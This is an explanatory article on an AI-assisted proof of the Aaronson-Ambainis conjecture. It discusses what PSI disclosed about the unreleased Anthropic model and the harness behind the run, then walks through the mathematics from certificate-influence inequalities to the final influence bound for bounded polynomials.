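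No good source identifies PSI's model as Fable 5.2. The evidence for it is circumstantial, and the best of it is a parallel from physics. On 7 November a preprint appeared about a sudden transition associated with the formation of black holes. A 2003 study had left open whether there is one abrupt transition or two gradual ones when the forces involved are weak. The answer depended on a coefficient that nobody had managed to calculate. The preprint gives its value and credits the calculation to an internal Claude research model without specifying a version, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic separately credited the same result to Fable 5.2, and later described it in more detail in *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems* (2026).

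So in early November, "an internal Claude model" could mean Fable 5.2 before its release. But Anthropic made that identification itself, and it has not made one for PSI's proof. The phrase could also describe any other model Anthropic was using internally, including one it never released.

The dates do not settle whether PSI's system used Fable 5.2. PSI told Aaronson about the proof "several weeks" before his post of 8 November, so the system probably found it in October or earlier. Anthropic could already have been testing Fable 5.2 by then, but the dates of PSI's run are not public. The summary at the top of Anthropic's release announcement is slight evidence that the system used a different model. It lists the black-hole results and Fermat's Last Theorem but not the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which would have been an impressive addition, but Anthropic may have left PSI to announce the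 proof.

Fable 5.2 is therefore only a reasonable guess. Even if it is right, PSI may have used an earlier version that differed from the one on sale. Which model PSI used matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment. If it was Fable 5.2, other researchers can now pay for something close to it and build their own harness around it, but they can't do that with a model Anthropic hasn't released.

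There may also have been more than one model. Turturean attributes the mathematical statements to "AI models" but mentions only one model for the run itself. He later used an instance of "a non-public Anthropic model" to draft the paper, and does not say whether it was the same model used in the run.

How PSI got access to an unreleased model is also unknown. The investors named by The Innermost Loop and Pulse 2.0 include people from OpenAI, Nvidia and Google DeepMind, but nobody from Anthropic. The run took place on PSI's own infrastructure, but PSI may not have had a copy of the model. Companies that use Claude normally run their own software and send requests over the internet to servers that hold the model, and PSI's harness probably worked the same way.

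### What PSI has not disclosed

The public record of the run consists mainly of the paper's AI disclosure, its one-page timeline and PSI's announcement. Together, they leave out most of the technical details.

| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic made it, and it was not public | Name, version, how PSI got access |
| Instances | There were several, with four functions | Their number, how many ran at once |
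| Duration | The first complete proof came on the third day | Dates, total length of the run |
| Computation | The run used PSI's infrastructure | Tokens, cost |
| Instructions | PSI later asked for work on related open problems | The prompts, including the first description of the task |
| Tools | Lean checked the proofs | Any others, such as internet search or programming |
| Attempts | The order of seven main steps | Failed ideas, earlier runs |
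| Harness | Turturean developed it at PSI | Its code and design |

The paper and the announcement link to a public repository for the paper and the Lean formalisation. Neither mentions a release of the harness, which Aaronson calls proprietary.

The cost of the run can't be estimated, even roughly, without the number of tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens of Fable 5.2 output, so 100 million tokens would cost $4,000 and ten billion would cost $400,000, not counting the text the instances read. A run of three days or more could fall anywhere in this range or outside it, depending on how many instances worked at once. PSI may also have paid a different price, or nothing, for a model that was not on sale.

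PSI has not reported the system's failed runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable the system is. PSI may have solved the conjecture on the first attempt, or after many unsuccessful runs on this and other problems. After the first complete proof, PSI ran the system on related open problems, which led to the two improvements to the theorem. The company has not said which problems it chose or whether the system solved any of them.

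## What did the system prove about yes-or-no functions?

PSI's system found and proved an inequality of this kind, which Turturean calls the two-sided inequality and Blanc and colleagues call the certificate-influence inequality. It holds for every yes-or-no function that gives both answers, whatever its degree. To state it, choose a fractional certificate at every input and divide 1 by its cost. Let A be the average of these numbers over all inputs, counting the no-inputs as 0, and let B be the average counting the yes-inputs as 0. Then

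largest influence ≥ 4AB.

Flipping a bit changes the value of a yes-or-no function by 0 or 1, so the influence of a bit is the fraction of inputs at which flipping it changes the answer.

A and B average the reciprocals of the costs, so an input whose certificate has a very high cost adds almost nothing to them, but it doesn't reduce what other inputs add. Take a function of 101 bits whose answer is yes if the first bit is 1, or if the other 100 bits are all 1. At the input with a 0 followed by 100 ones, flipping any one of those ones changes the answer, so the certificate has cost 100. If the first bit is 1, a weight of 1 on that bit is enough, so the cost is 1. At a no-input, a weight of 1 on the first bit and on one other 0 is enough, so the cost is 2. A is therefore about 1/2, B is about 1/4, and the inequality guarantees an influence of about 1/2. (The first bit's influence is actually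 almost 1.) A bound based on the largest costs, 100 for yes-inputs and 2 for no-inputs, would guarantee only 1/200.

A version of the OSSS inequality that uses the average number of bits a decision tree reads also works for this function. But that version requires a decision tree, while the two-sided inequality requires only certificates. The two-sided inequality also still works when certificates are occasionally very large, as happens when a polynomial is compared with a threshold.

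Blanc and colleagues point out that median costs would be enough to prove the conjecture. If p is the fraction of yes-inputs, and the median costs are m₁ among yes-inputs and m₀ among no-inputs, the two-sided inequality guarantees an influence of at least p(1 − p)/(m₀m₁). They do not know a substantially simpler proof of this weaker version.

### Two small examples

The AND function of two bits answers yes only at 11. Its cheapest certificates are easy to find by hand.

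| Input | Answer | Flips that change the answer | Weights on bits 1 and 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | yes | bit 1, bit 2, or both | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 10 | no | bit 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 01 | no | bit 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 00 | no | both together | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |

One of the four inputs is a yes-input, and its certificate has 2 bits, so A = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The three no-inputs have 1-bit certificates, so B = 3/4. The inequality therefore guarantees an influence of at least 4 × 1/8 × 3/4 = 3/8. Flipping bit 1 changes the answer exactly when bit 2 is 1, so bit 1's true influence is 1/2, as is bit 2's.

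The constant 4 is the best possible, because the guarantee holds with equality for the function that copies bit 1. A weight of 1 on bit 1 is a certificate at every input, so A and B are both 1/2 and 4AB = 1. Flipping bit 1 always changes the answer, so bit 1 also has influence 1.

### Why the inequality needs both averages

The tribes function, which refuted Lovett and Zhang's geometric conjecture, also shows why the bound has to include certificate sizes for both yes-inputs and no-inputs. With tribes of ten bits, a certificate needs 10 bits at a yes-input and 1,024 at a no-input, so A is about 0.063 and B about 0.00036. The inequality guarantees an influence of at least 0.00009, and the true value is 0.0007.

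If we ignored the cost of the no-inputs and replaced B with their share of all inputs, 0.37, the bound would become 0.093, about 130 times the true influence. With tribes of 20 bits, it would be too large by a factor of about 66,000. If we swap the yes and no answers, ignoring the cost of the yes-inputs fails in the same way.

In Lovett and Zhang's geometric terms, when the certificates are as small as possible, A is the average distance from the yes-inputs to the convex hull of the no-inputs, and B is the average distance from the no-inputs to the convex hull of the yes-inputs. Both averages are over all inputs, as before.

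### The bijection theorem

The proof begins with the problem of rearranging all the yes-inputs of a function so that each one moves to a yes-input that differs from it in as many bits as possible. This problem does not involve certificates. An input's best destination would be its opposite, which has every bit flipped. But if the opposite is a no-input, some of the bits have to stay the same.

The bijection theorem limits how often each bit stays the same. Let bᵢ be the number of yes-inputs at which flipping bit i gives a no-input. For a function of n bits, this is 2^(n−1) times the influence of bit i. At each yes-input, choose a wing, as in Reimer's Butterfly Lemma (a set of bits that we can flip freely without reaching a no-input). By the theorem, there is a bijection, meaning a rearrangement in which no two yes-inputs go to the same place, with two properties:

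- Every yes-input changes all the bits in its wing.
- For each bit i, at most bᵢ yes-inputs keep that bit.

Without the limit on kept bits, this is equivalent to Reimer's lemma. The limit is new and connects the lemma to influence.

The inputs 11, 10 and 01, which illustrated Reimer's lemma earlier, are the yes-inputs of the OR function of two bits. The same rearrangement, 11 → 01, 10 → 11, 01 → 10, also meets the new limit with the same wings (bit 1 at 11 and 01, bit 2 at 10). Only 10 keeps bit 1, and only 11 keeps bit 2. The theorem allows one input to keep each bit, because flipping bit 1 leads to the no-input 00 only from 10, and flipping bit 2 leads there only from 01.

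Each requirement is easier to meet without the others. If several inputs could share a destination, we could respect the wings by flipping exactly the bits in each wing. If there were no wings, Blanc and colleagues show that it would be enough to go through the bits in order, flipping the current bit of each input unless that would produce a no-input. Each step only swaps pairs of yes-inputs, so the result is a bijection, and exactly bᵢ inputs end up keeping bit i.

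This procedure can violate the wings. On the OR function, it sends 11 to 01, which is wrong if the wing at 11 is bit 2. Blanc and colleagues found that such a rearrangement cannot always be repaired afterwards, even with three bits. For some rearrangements, any change that respects the wings makes some bit stay the same more often than before.

### How a determinant yields the bijection

Turturean's proof uses a determinant to handle all rearrangements at once. The determinant of a square table is a sum over all the ways to pick one entry from each row without using any column twice. Each term is the product of the picked entries, with a plus or minus sign set by a fixed rule.

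The table here has one row and one column for each yes-input. Its entries use one symbol for each bit, s₁ to sₙ, as an indeterminate, which means a variable that never has to take a value. The entry in row x and column z is the product of the symbols of all bits on which x and z agree, or 1 if they agree on none. For the OR function the table is:

| | 11 | 10 | 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **11** | s₁s₂ | s₁ | s₂ |
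| **10** | s₁ | s₁s₂ | 1 |
| **01** | s₂ | 1 | s₁s₂ |

Picking the entry in row x and column z corresponds to moving x to z. Each rearrangement of the yes-inputs therefore contributes one product. In that product, the exponent of sᵢ is the number of inputs that keep bit i, so we want a term with small exponents.

For the OR function, the determinant is s₁s₂(1 − s₁²)(1 − s₂²). Its lowest-degree term is s₁s₂, which stands for rearrangements that keep each bit once. Three of the six rearrangements contribute this term, two with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so one copy remains.

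In general, the products in a determinant might all cancel, so the proof first has to show that this determinant is not zero. Only the rearrangement that leaves every input in place keeps every bit every time, so its product has nothing to cancel with. The determinant is therefore not zero and has at least one term of lowest degree.

The next step shows that in every such term the exponent of sᵢ is at most bᵢ. The proof pairs up the yes-inputs that differ only in bit i and, in each pair, subtracts sᵢ times one input's row from the other's. This leaves the determinant unchanged, and every entry of the new row is either 0 or a multiple of 1 − sᵢ². If there are e pairs, the determinant is therefore (1 − sᵢ²)^e times another polynomial.

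The yes-inputs are these e pairs and the bᵢ inputs without a partner, so the table has 2e + bᵢ rows. Each row contributes at most one factor of sᵢ to each product in the determinant, so the determinant has degree at most 2e + bᵢ in sᵢ. Dividing out (1 − sᵢ²)^e lowers the degree by 2e, so the remaining polynomial has degree at most bᵢ. Multiplying by (1 − sᵢ²)^e does not change the terms of lowest degree, because the factor's constant term is 1 and its other terms raise the degree.

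The wings require a second table, which is the same as the original except that the entry in row x and column z is 0 if x and z agree on any bit of x's wing. A rearrangement that violates a wing therefore contributes nothing. We can build each row of this table from rows of the original. If x's wing is only bit i, we start with the row of x and subtract sᵢ times the row of x with bit i flipped. This gives the new row multiplied by 1 − sᵢ². For a larger wing, the same calculation uses the rows of all inputs reachable by flipping bits in the wing. The original table contains all these rows because flipping wing bits never leads to a no-input.

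All the extra factors in this calculation again start with 1, so the two determinants have the same terms of lowest degree. The second determinant therefore has a term in which each exponent is at most the corresponding bᵢ. At least one rearrangement allowed by the wings must have produced that term, and this rearrangement is the bijection. In the OR example, the second determinant is s₁s₂, which comes from 11 → 01, 10 → 11, 01 → 10. The other two rearrangements that gave s₁s₂ in the first determinant don't contribute to the second, because they send 11 to itself or to 10, which its wing doesn't allow.

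The proof only needs a suitable term to exist, so nobody has to compute these determinants. Computing them would be hopeless for large functions, because the tables can have almost 2^n rows. Since the proof only shows that the bijection exists, it gives no practical way to find it, and Turturean lists a direct construction as an open problem.

Reimer proved his lemma with linear algebra too, but he assigned a vector to each input and did the main step in arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1. The entries in Turturean's table are polynomials with integer coefficients, so their exponents can count how often each bit stays the same. The table is closely related to a matrix that Alexander Varchenko studied in 1993 in work on arrangements of planes. The determinant of that matrix also splits into factors like 1 − sᵢ².

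### From the bijection to distances

To use the bijection, the proof gives each bit i a positive length ℓᵢ. These lengths are arbitrary until the last step, which sets their values.

Let x be a yes-input whose opposite, y, is a no-input. Suppose we want to get from y back to a yes-input by flipping only bits outside x's wing. The bijection gives one way to do it. It sends x to a yes-input z, and flipping the bits that x keeps, none of which is in the wing, turns y into z. The shortest way back, measured by the total length of the flipped bits, is therefore no longer than the total length of the bits that x keeps.

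Now add this up over all such x. Since at most bᵢ inputs keep bit i, the result is the determinant inequality:

sum of the shortest ways back ≤ ℓ₁b₁ + ℓ₂b₂ + … + ℓₙbₙ.

A way back can be long on average only if some bits have large influence. This would be true even without wings, but the next step depends on ruling out certain shortcuts, which the wings allow us to do.

### Opposite inputs

Fractional certificates now give a lower bound on the way back. Let cᵢ(x) be the weight of bit i in the certificate at x. If all lengths are 1, define the overlap of the certificates at x and y as

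c₁(x)c₁(y) + c₂(x)c₂(y) + … + cₙ(x)cₙ(y).

We call a bit heavy if its weight at y is larger than this overlap. The weights of the heavy bits at x must add up to less than 1, because otherwise they alone would contribute more than the whole overlap. Flipping any combination of the heavy bits at x then leaves the answer at yes, by the definition of a certificate. So the heavy bits form a wing at x, and we can forbid them on the way back from y.

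Any way back from y changes the answer, so the bits it flips must have total weight at least 1 at y. But each permitted bit weighs no more than the overlap. The way back therefore takes at least 1/overlap flips. Combining this with the determinant inequality gives the antipodal inequality:

sum of 1/overlap(x, y) ≤ b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ,

where the sum runs over all yes-inputs x whose opposite y is a no-input.

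In the majority function on 101 bits, for example, if x is all ones and y is all zeros, each certificate puts a weight of 1/51 on every bit. The overlap is therefore 101/51², or about 0.039. This gives a lower bound of 26 on the number of flips needed to get from all zeros to a yes-input, while the true number is 51.

With general lengths, the argument is the same except that it uses weight per unit of length. Each product in the overlap is divided by ℓᵢ, and the right-hand side becomes ℓ₁b₁ + … + ℓₙbₙ.

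Kahn, Saks and Smyth had already used certificates at opposite inputs to choose the wings for Reimer's lemma. Their certificates were ordinary sets of bits, with no small weights to handle. The new part is the cutoff between heavy and light bits, which turns two lists of weights into a wing and a distance.

### All pairs of inputs

Most pairs of inputs are not opposites, but any two inputs become opposites if we fix the bits on which they agree. For example, 1101 and 1000 agree on bits 1 and 3. If we fix those bits, only four inputs remain, which form a square with 1101 and 1000 at opposite corners. The inputs that remain after we fix some bits form a subcube. The original certificates still work inside every subcube once we drop the weights on the fixed bits, so the antipodal inequality holds there too.

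The proof adds up all these inequalities. Each pair made of a yes-input and a no-input is an opposite pair in exactly one subcube. On the right-hand side, two neighbouring inputs that differ only in bit i appear together in 2^(n−1) subcubes, because every other bit can be either fixed or free. Written with averages over all pairs of inputs, the total is the all-pairs inequality:

4 × average of 1/overlap(x, y) ≤ ℓ₁I₁ + ℓ₂I₂ + … + ℓₙIₙ,

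where Iᵢ is the influence of bit i. The average counts a pair as 0 unless x is a yes-input and y is a no-input, and the overlap now includes only bits on which x and y differ.

For the AND function with all lengths equal to 1, three of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs qualify, and each has overlap 1. The left-hand side is therefore 4 × 3/16 = 3/4, while the influences add up to 1.

Reimer used the same reduction to subcubes to get from his lemma to the van den Berg-Kesten conjecture, and Kahn, Saks and Smyth used it for their inequality. The quantity the proof adds up in each subcube is new. With ordinary certificates and equal lengths, the overlap is always at least 1, because if the certificates of a yes-input and a no-input shared no bit on which the inputs differ, some third input would satisfy both. The inequality would then already follow from the known fact that the influences add up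 to at least four times the variance. Fractional certificates can overlap much less. In the majority example, the pair of all ones and all zeros counts almost 26 times as much as it would with an overlap of 1.

Blanc and colleagues instead extend the bijection theorem to all pairs first, in what they call the routing lemma, and then bring in the certificates. For each yes-input x and no-input y, the routing lemma gives a yes-input that lies between them, avoids the wing and is close to y on average. Even without wings, this strengthens the familiar fact about the sum of the influences, because each pair is now weighted by the number of flips between y and the nearest yes-input. For the AND function, 00 is two flips away from 11 and the other two no-inputs are one flip away. The average over all 16 pairs is 4/16, which equals a quarter of the total influence, so the two sides of the stronger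 inequality are equal.

### Removing the lengths

With equal lengths, the all-pairs inequality bounds only the sum of the influences. To find a single influential bit, we can use the fact that the inequality's right-hand side is at most the largest influence times the total length of all the bits. But if every length is 1, the total is n, the number of bits, and the bound becomes useless for long inputs. Making a bit short when the certificates at the yes-inputs put little weight on it solves this problem.

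The simplest choice comes from Blanc and colleagues. At each yes-input, divide the weight of bit i by the square of the certificate's cost. Let ℓᵢ be the average of this over all inputs, counting the no-inputs as 0. At each yes-input, the weights of all the bits add up to the cost, so these quotients add up to 1/cost. The total length is therefore A, which is never more than 1, no matter how many bits there are. (If some length comes out as 0, we can add a tiny amount and let it shrink to nothing at the end.)

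The rest uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the square of the average of a product is at most the product of the average squares. For each pair of a yes-input x and a no-input y, write 1/(cost(x) · cost(y)) as the product of

√overlap(x, y) / (cost(x) · cost(y)) and 1/√overlap(x, y).

The average of this product over all pairs is AB, since x and y are independent. Cauchy-Schwarz then gives

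(AB)² ≤ average of overlap(x, y)/(cost(x)² · cost(y)²) × average of 1/overlap(x, y).

The lengths make the average containing the costs easy to bound. Including the bits on which x and y agree can only increase this average, and it then splits into one term for each bit. In each term, the average over x is exactly ℓᵢ, which cancels the division by ℓᵢ in the overlap. This leaves the average over y, which sums to B over all the bits, so the average containing the costs is at most B. By the all-pairs inequality, the average of 1/overlap is at most a quarter of the largest influence times A. So (AB)² is at most AB times a quarter of the largest influence, and dividing by AB gives the two-sided inequality.

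Turturean's own version defines the lengths symmetrically, from the certificates on both sides, and requires a second use of Cauchy-Schwarz. This last step does not use Reimer's lemma. For the function that copies bit 1, the determinant, antipodal and all-pairs inequalities and the final result are all exact.

### A shorter proof of a special case

Huffstutler and colleagues showed that a simpler statement is enough for their simulation of quantum algorithms. Suppose a fraction δ₁ of all inputs are yes-inputs with certificates of cost at most γ₁, and a fraction δ₀ are no-inputs with certificates of cost at most γ₀. Then some bit has influence at least δ₀δ₁/(γ₀γ₁). This follows from the two-sided inequality, which gives a bound four times as large. There is no condition on the certificates at other inputs.

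Their direct proof uses the same determinant but not Cauchy-Schwarz. They first fix the lengths in proportion to the average certificate of the cheap yes-inputs, and call a bit heavy at a no-input if its weight there exceeds its length. For each cheap no-input, the heavy bits then form a wing for at least half of the cheap yes-inputs, which leaves enough pairs for the rest of the argument. Before Turturean's paper appeared, they had worked on their approach for four months with ChatGPT's help but had not found a substitute for his inequality.

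## How does this give an influential variable for every bounded polynomial?

The two-sided inequality applies only to functions with two values, while an acceptance probability can take any value in its range. The rest of the proof finds small certificates for such a polynomial f, cuts f into yes-or-no functions, and then uses a variable's influence on those functions to show that it influences f. In the formulas below, which follow Turturean, bits are −1 or 1, f takes values from −1 to 1, and a variable's influence on f is a quarter of the average squared change in f when that variable is flipped. Influence on a yes-or-no function is defined as before.

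### Why low-degree polynomials have cheap certificates

A polynomial of degree d with values from −1 to 1 has a fractional certificate of size at most π²d² at every input. Agarwal and Ben-David had already proved a bound with half that constant (their π²/4, for values from 0 to 1, becomes π²/2 when the range doubles). Turturean proves the π²d² bound by their method, using a simpler, slightly weaker tool to keep his paper self-contained.

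The tool is a fact about polynomials in one variable, due to Andrey Markov. If a polynomial of degree D stays between −1 and 1 on an interval of length 2, its slope at either end is at most D². (Markov's better-known inequality, about averages, is the one that limits the running time of the classical simulation.)

This can be used at an input x by sliding any group of bits, all at the same speed, from their current values to the opposite ones. Each value f takes along the way is an average of its values at actual inputs, so f stays between −1 and 1. It is also a polynomial of degree at most d in the distance travelled, so its initial slope is at most d² in size. Each bit contributes to this slope half the change that flipping it on its own would cause, because f is linear in each bit and the bit travels a distance of 2. The changes from flipping each bit in the group on its own therefore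 add up to at most 2d² in size. Applying this separately to the bits whose flips raise f and those whose flips lower it shows that the sizes of all the single-bit changes at x add up to at most 4d².

A certificate also has to cover flips of whole sets of bits. If the sets do not overlap, we can give each set a switch that flips all its bits. Then f is a polynomial of degree at most d in the switches, and the same bound holds. But a bit in N overlapping sets depends on N switches. Multiplying those switches together could raise the degree by a factor of N and the bound by a factor of N².

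Chebyshev polynomials achieve the same result with a degree of only about (π/2)√N. The Chebyshev polynomial T_m satisfies T_m(cos θ) = cos(mθ), so it equals 1 at 1, equals −1 at cos(π/m), and stays between −1 and 1 on the whole interval [−1, 1]. Turturean evaluates T_m at 1 − k(1 − cos(π/m)), where k is the number of switches that are on. If no switch is on, the bit keeps its value, and if exactly one is on, the bit flips. If several are on, the bit ends up somewhere between −1 and 1, which is acceptable because f is bounded there too.

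When each bit lies in at most N = 100 sets, m = 16 is enough. The changes from flipping the sets then add up to at most 4 × 16² × d² = 1,024d², compared with 40,000d² if we multiply the switches. For large N, the bound approaches π²d²N. So if we weight the sets so that those containing any one bit have a total weight of at most 1, the weighted sum of the changes is at most π²d².

Linear programming duality turns this into a certificate, which assigns a number to each bit so that the numbers in every set of bits add up to at least the change that flipping the set causes. By duality, the smallest possible total for a certificate equals the largest weighted sum of changes. The four-bit polynomial from PSI's announcement, 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, illustrates this equality. Its certificate at 0000 has a total of 0.8. Flipping bit 4, bit 3, or bits 1 and 2 together changes the value by 0.5,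 0.1 and 0.2, respectively. These sets don't overlap and their changes also add up to 0.8, so no certificate at 0000 can have a smaller total.

The order d² is the best possible. If f is T_d applied to the average of n bits, the single-bit changes at the all-ones input add up to nearly 2d² when n is large, and any certificate has to cover them. The best constant therefore lies between 2 and π²/2 (about 4.9), but its exact value is an open question.

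From here on, the proof uses the degree only through two numbers, K and L. K = π²d² is the bound on the cost of the certificates. L is the total average change, which is the sum over all bits i of L_i, the average absolute change in f when bit i flips. L is at most 4d² because the single-bit changes add up to at most 4d² at every input. Even without this bound, L could not exceed K, because a certificate has to cover every single-bit flip. The 4d² bound therefore improves only the constant in the final theorem. Blanc and colleagues don't use it, so the certificate bound is the only step of their version that uses the degree.

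### Cutting the polynomial at a level

For any level t, the cut function is true when f(x) is greater than t and false otherwise. Dividing the certificate of f at x by |f(x) − t| gives a certificate for the cut function, because any set of flips that changes the cut function's value moves f across t, which changes f by at least |f(x) − t|. The new certificate has size at most K/|f(x) − t|.

Inputs near the level are expensive, but they do little harm because the two-sided inequality averages the reciprocals of the costs. Each reciprocal is at least |f(x) − t|/K. Let P be the average amount by which f exceeds t, counting 0 where it does not, and let Q be the average amount by which it falls short. Then some bit has influence at least

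4PQ/K²

on the cut function. If t is the mean of f, then P and Q are both σ/2, where σ is the average distance of f from its mean, and the bound becomes σ²/K².

The remaining step is to get from the cut function back to f. A bit can have a large influence on the cut function but little on f if many of f's values are close to the level. For example, cutting the average of 10,001 bits at 0 gives the majority function. Flipping one bit changes the majority on about 0.8 percent of inputs, but the bit's influence on the average is only 10⁻⁸.

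### Finishing with a suitable level

Blanc and colleagues deal with crowding by picking the level at random within σ/4 of the mean. P and Q are still at least σ/4, so some bit has influence of order σ²/K² on the cut function. Whenever flipping a bit moves f across the level, either the larger of the two values of f is within a small distance θ of the level, or the flip changes f by more than θ.

The chance that f lies within θ of a random level is at most 2θ/σ. Flipping a bit changes f by more than θ on at most a fraction of inputs proportional to the bit's influence on f divided by θ². If θ is a small enough multiple of σ³/K², inputs where f is within θ of the level account for at most half of the influence on the cut function. Changes larger than θ must account for the rest, so some bit has influence on f of order at least θ²σ²/K², which is σ⁸/K⁶. Since σ is at least half the variance and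 K is of order d², this proves the conjecture with a bound of order Var⁸/d¹². The system's first complete proof had the same exponents.

Huffstutler and colleagues get from yes-or-no functions to polynomials by deriving an influential variable from a classical simulation, rather than a simulation from an influential variable. They set aside the inputs where the polynomial is close to its mean and ask, on the other inputs, whether it is above or below the mean. By their simulation theorem, a decision tree of depth at most of order d⁶/Var⁵ answers this correctly on most of those inputs. The tree's answers are correlated with the polynomial, and by a version of the OSSS inequality, a function correlated with a shallow decision tree has an influential variable. The resulting bound on that variable's influence is of order Var¹²/d¹², mainly because it depends on the square of the tree's depth.

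### Using all levels at once

Turturean's final version applies the all-pairs inequality to the cut function at every level, rather than choosing one, and integrates over t. It uses the form of the inequality from before the step that removes the lengths ℓᵢ.

Take two inputs x and y with f(y) < f(x). They give different answers when t lies between f(y) and f(x). At such a level, the certificates of the cut function are those of f divided by f(x) − t and t − f(y), so the pair contributes

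(f(x) − t)(t − f(y)) / overlap(x, y)

to the inequality, where the overlap is that of f's own certificates. Integrating this over t gives (f(x) − f(y))³/6 divided by the overlap.

The other side of the inequality contains each bit's influence on the cut function. If flipping bit i moves f from 0.2 to 0.5, it changes the cut function's value at the levels between 0.2 and 0.5, a range of length 0.3. Integrating bit i's influence over all levels therefore gives exactly L_i, the average absolute change in f when bit i is flipped. This removes the problem of crowding. For the average of n bits, each bit's influence is about 0.8/√n at level 0 but close to zero at levels several multiples of 1/√n away. Its integral over all levels is 2/n, the amount one flip changes the average.

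The result is

4 × average of (f(x) − f(y))³ / (6 · overlap(x, y)) ≤ ℓ₁L₁ + ℓ₂L₂ + … + ℓₙLₙ,

where the average is over all pairs of inputs and counts a pair as 0 unless f(x) > f(y).

Now let m be a median of f, and keep only the pairs in which f(x) is above m and f(y) is not. Replacing f(x) − f(y) by the smaller number f(x) − m makes the left-hand side smaller still. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument that removed the lengths for yes-or-no functions then works here too, and it bounds the average cubed distance of f above its median. Doing the same for −f covers the values below the median. Together, the two bounds give

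average of |f − m|³ ≤ 6K² × largest L_i.

The left-hand side is at least Var^(3/2), so some bit has average absolute change at least Var^(3/2)/(6K²), or Var^(3/2)/(6π⁴d⁴).

This already proves a version of the conjecture. Aaronson and Ambainis first stated it for absolute changes, and they showed that this version is equivalent to the one for squared changes. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so a bit's influence on f is at least L_i²/4. Some bit therefore has influence at least Var³/(144π⁸d⁸).

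### Averaging out the weak variables

Squaring L_i is wasteful when L_i is small. The last step avoids it by comparing each bit's influence with L_i itself. Call a bit weak if its influence is less than

(2 Var / 5L) × L_i.

The L_i add up to L, so the influences of all the weak bits total at most two fifths of the variance.

Let h be the average of f over all settings of the weak bits. Averaging over one bit lowers the variance by exactly that bit's influence and does not raise the influence of any other bit, so h keeps at least three fifths of the variance. Averaging the certificates in the same way gives certificates for h that still satisfy the bound K. Each bit's average absolute change is no larger in h than in f, and the weak bits no longer affect h.

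The bound from the previous step also applies to h. It gives a bit whose average absolute change in h is at least (3 Var/5)^(3/2)/(6K²). This bit cannot be weak, because it does affect h. Its influence on f is therefore at least 2 Var/(5L) times its average absolute change, which comes to

(√15/125) × Var^(5/2) / (L K²).

(The fraction 2/5 in the definition of "weak" is the choice that makes this constant largest.) Putting in L ≤ 4d² and K = π²d² gives the main theorem: some variable has influence at least

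√15/(500π⁴) × Var^(5/2)/d⁶.

The constant is about 0.00008. The cubed distances account for 3/2 of the exponent 5/2, and the comparison with L_i accounts for the remaining 1. K² contributes d⁴ and L contributes d².

For polynomials with values from 0 to 1 and variance v, the bound becomes 0.0025 · v^(5/2)/d⁶. Since v is at most 1/4, this is at least 0.32(v/d)⁶. And since v/d is also at most 1/4, which is less than 0.32, the bound is at least (v/d)⁷. With Agarwal and Ben-David's better constant, the factor of 0.32 would be 1.3, so the exponent could be 6. A sharper bound on L, by Yuval Filmus, Hamed Hatami, Nathan Keller and Noam Lifshitz, would double the factor again.

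### How much better could the bound be?

The average of n bits, f = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, is a useful test of the bounds. It has degree 1 and variance 1/n. Flipping any bit changes it by 2/n, so every variable has influence 1/n². The table shows the order of each bound in general and for this function.

| Way of finishing | Bound | For the average of n bits |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (Huffstutler and colleagues) | Var¹²/d¹² | 1/n¹² |
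| Random level (Blanc and colleagues) | Var⁸/d¹² | 1/n⁸ |
| All levels, then squaring (Turturean) | Var³/d⁸ | 1/n³ |
| All levels, then averaging (Turturean) | Var^(5/2)/d⁶ | 1/n^(5/2) |
| True value | | 1/n² |

Much of the gap for the random level comes from replacing σ with the variance at the end. For this function σ is about 0.8/√n, so σ⁸/K⁶ is of order 1/n⁴. Blanc and colleagues did not try to optimise their exponents.

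Turturean's best bound is too low by a factor of order √n. The loss occurs before the averaging step, in the bound on the average absolute change, which guarantees only n^(−3/2)/24 when the true value is 2/n. The certificates don't cause the loss, because a weight of 2/n on every bit works at every input, and its total weight of 2 is the smallest possible. The two-sided inequality itself loses a factor of this order on the majority function, where typical inputs need certificates of total weight around √n, whether the answer is yes or no. The inequality therefore guarantees an influence of order 1/n, while the true value is of order 1/√n.

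The same function shows that the exponent of the variance must be at least 2. If a bound of the form c · Var^α/d^β holds for all bounded polynomials, then 1/n² must be at least c/n^α for every n, which is impossible when α is less than 2. For degree 1, α = 2 is also enough. The absolute values of the variables' coefficients add up to at most 1, and the variance is the sum of the coefficients' squares, so the largest absolute value is at least the variance. A variable's influence is the square of its coefficient, so the largest influence is at least Var².

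The exponent of the degree can't fall below 2 either, as the tribes function shows. Grover's algorithm can search 2^w tribes for a unanimous one with about 2^(w/2) checks of w bits each. If it is repeated a few times to make errors rare, its acceptance probability is a polynomial very close to the tribes function, with degree about √n up to logarithmic factors. Every variable's influence is about 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, while the variance does not shrink as n grows.

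The best exponents are unknown, but the variance exponent lies between 2 and 5/2 and the degree exponent between 2 and 6. Turturean asks whether every function with certificates of cost at most K has a variable with influence of order at least Var²/K². The two-sided inequality shows this for yes-or-no functions. If it holds for all functions, the certificate bound immediately improves the main theorem to order Var²/d⁴.

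## In what order did the system find the proof?

The paper presents the proof in logical order, from the bijection theorem up to the bound for polynomials, but the system found it in a different order. Turturean ends the paper with a timeline that ranks seven main items twice, by when the system first proposed each item and by when it first wrote down a proof.

The literature search that found the results of Reimer and of Kahn, Saks and Smyth came before all seven, as did the goal of extending those results to fractional certificates. The rest of the work went as follows.

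| | Order proposed | Order proved |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided inequality | 1 | 3 |
| Integration over all levels | 2 | 6 |
| Antipodal inequality | 3 | 1 |
| All-pairs inequality | 4 | 3 |
| Determinant inequality | 5 | 1 |
| Bijection theorem | 6 | 3 |
| Averaging over coordinates | 7 | 7 |

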